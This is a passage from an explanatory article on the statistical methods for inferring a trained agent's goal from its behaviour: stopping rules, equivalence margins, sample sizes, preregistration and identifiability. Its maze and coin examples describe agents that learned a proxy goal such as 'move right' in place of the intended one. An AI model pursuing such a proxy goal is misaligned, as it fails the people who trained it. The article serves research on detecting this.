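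Likelihood ratios also let a researcher check the result after every episode. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, compare the ratio to the winnings of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against a hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. So a researcher who stops as soon as the ratio against "get the coin" reaches 20 will wrongly reject that goal at most 5% of the time, provided the predictions were fixed beforehand and are accurate. Patra and Jha simulated studies with 100 checks each, and a method based on such bets gave false positives in 2.2% of them, compared with 37.6% for an unadjusted p-value.

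### Differences too small to matter

The smallest effect of interest is the smallest difference that would matter for the claim. In a test of goals, researchers can set it using the behavior each candidate goal predicts. If an agent with the goal "move right" would collect 20% of coins and one with the goal "get the coin" would collect 90%, a change in training that raises the share from 20% to 25% has not given the agents a new goal, even if the difference is highly statistically significant. A researcher might decide in advance to count only a rise of at least 35 percentage points, half the distance between the predictions, as evidence of a new goal.

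There are two ways to apply such a minimum. Reveron-Fonseca required the estimated difference to reach 15 points and its interval to exclude zero. Patra and Jha describe a stricter approach, the minimum-effect test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect below the minimum. An estimate of 16 points with an interval from 2 to 30 would satisfy Reveron-Fonseca's rule but fail the minimum-effect test.

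The margin in a claim of equivalence is also a smallest effect of interest. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. With a margin of ±0.10, one test checks whether the data rule out a difference of −0.10 or lower, and the other checks whether they rule out +0.10 or higher. Requiring both to succeed at the 5% level is the same as the interval check described earlier, but with a 90% interval. A 95% interval isn't needed because a true difference can't lie beyond both ends of the margin, so only one of the two tests can wrongly succeed.

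An effect can differ significantly from zero and still be equivalent to zero for practical purposes. The 3.3-point advantage of the network with memory is an example, because its interval excludes zero but lies well inside ±15 points. With few seeds, the most common outcome is that neither the test for a difference nor the test for equivalence succeeds, and the study then supports neither conclusion.

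If the true difference is zero, the number of agents needed for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where *V* is the variance of the agents' differences between conditions and δ is the margin. With a standard deviation of 0.37 and a margin of 0.10, this gives 118 agents. (The earlier figure of 144 was for a 95% interval.) If the true difference is 0.05 instead of zero, the number rises to about 340.

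For two separately trained groups, *V* is the sum of the two variances, and the result is the number of runs per group. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) applies this version to two training methods with two runs each. Each run's score measured how well it recognized unfamiliar images, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection. The average scores differed by only 0.006, less than the margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval extended beyond that margin in both directions, from −0.032 to 0.043. With two runs per method, the study had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. Knopov and Shvai calculate that it needed 12 per method even if the methods were identical, but they stress that this figure is rough because two runs per method are too few to estimate the variance well.

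They also tested the common approach of running a small pilot and entering its variance in the formula. They drew pilots of five runs per group from 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seed, then ran the main experiment at the size the formula gave. With a margin of 0.0173, the main experiment established equivalence 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. When they replaced the pilot's variance with the upper end of an 80% confidence bound, the rate rose to 80%, but the experiment needed about 50% more runs.

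The hardest part is choosing the margin. Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. This is a poor rule for trained agents. With ten agents and a standard deviation of 0.37, the margin would be about ±0.34, so a shift of a third of all choices from one object to the other could count as no difference.

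Choosing the margin after seeing the data is worse, since some margin will always be wide enough to contain the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, reports the smallest margin that each interval fits inside, but rightly describes these margins as bounds on the effect, not as proof of equivalence. For one replication the margin was ±0.427, and the paper recommends treating that result as inconclusive.

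### Fixing the rules beforehand

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on language models especially need it, because researchers can vary many details and each new attempt takes only seconds. She tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and rule for outliers, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have reported three models that all showed anchoring, and readers would have thought the result was robust.

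Agents take longer to train than to test, and once they are trained, a researcher can quickly test them in many ways. Before the test, the researcher should therefore record the candidate goals and their predictions, the smallest effect of interest, and the rules for excluding agents or episodes.

Exclusions are easy to overlook. The 89% preference for the yellow gem was calculated without the mazes in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This exclusion is reasonable, because even an agent that wants the gem would touch the line first in those mazes. But a researcher who chooses an exclusion rule after seeing the episodes could remove mostly inconvenient ones, even with a rule that seems equally reasonable.

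Reveron-Fonseca fixed his main hypotheses and thresholds in a written design, though he didn't register it publicly, and kept the 64 final levels sealed until he had committed to the analysis. But he added the large network without the time step after looking at 46 of the 80 planned runs, and gave the time step to the erased network and the small one only after seeing the main result. He labels these comparisons exploratory, although they are the most direct evidence for the clock explanation. In each of them, the time step raised success by 24 to 29 points and helped on all ten seeds. Choices made after seeing results are unlikely to have produced effects that large and consistent, but repeating the experiment with these networks planned from the start would give better evidence.

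Some evidence suggests that committing to a plan in advance changes what researchers report. Patra and Jha cite a comparison in psychology in which 96% of ordinary articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of articles that journals had accepted based on the plan alone. The two groups may also have studied different kinds of hypotheses, so selective reporting may not explain the whole gap.

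### Does behavior ever single out a goal?

Critics can object that no amount of behavior identifies a goal, since some other goal would always have produced the same actions. This is a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) notes that behavior in a single fixed environment can't identify the reward function.

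Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity about which reward function explains an agent's behavior. Some reward functions lead to the same choices everywhere, as when one doubles every reward in the other, so the ambiguity makes no difference to predictions. Others would lead to different choices in some situation the researcher hasn't observed. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely change how the environment responds to actions can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible, with a small number of experiments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a related result for agents whose training rewards some randomness in their actions, showing that their behavior in sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant.

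These results support altering the test environment, but they rest on assumptions that trained agents don't meet. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if, among other conditions, the agent perfectly maximizes its utility and perfectly generalizes to new environments. Some maze agents became less capable merely because a line was blue. When such an agent fails to reach an object, reaching it may not be the agent's goal, or the agent may be unable to recognize the object.

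Testing in more environments also doesn't establish how the agent will behave in an untested one. Two goals can produce the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. The same can happen with any finite set of tests. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how an agent may act in a new environment, given its past behavior and the assumption that it acts on an internal model of the world. They describe these bounds as a theoretical limit on predictions from behavior alone.

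A more radical objection is that the network may contain no definite goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then tried to train classifiers to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers failed, and the paper argues that networks don't directly encode goals. The failure of a few classifiers on raw weights is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. The objection also doesn't affect researchers who, like Koch and colleagues, use "goal" to mean a description that predicts what the agent will do.

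Researchers can measure whether such a description works. Brown and Young gave each of an agent's possible target objects a single score and predicted that the agent would prefer the higher-scoring object in any pair. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training did not require the agents' preferences to be this consistent. But the scores don't explain why an agent prefers one object to another, and an agent that relied on one color grid could produce equally consistent scores.

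Ruling out a goal is also much easier than establishing one. Langosco and colleagues concede that other goals might explain their agents' behavior, and argue that showing a plausible proxy is enough. They can show that an agent is not pursuing the coin with only competent behavior that the goal "get the coin" fails to predict. But showing that its goal is to move right would require ruling out every other goal that predicts the same behavior, including goals nobody has thought of.
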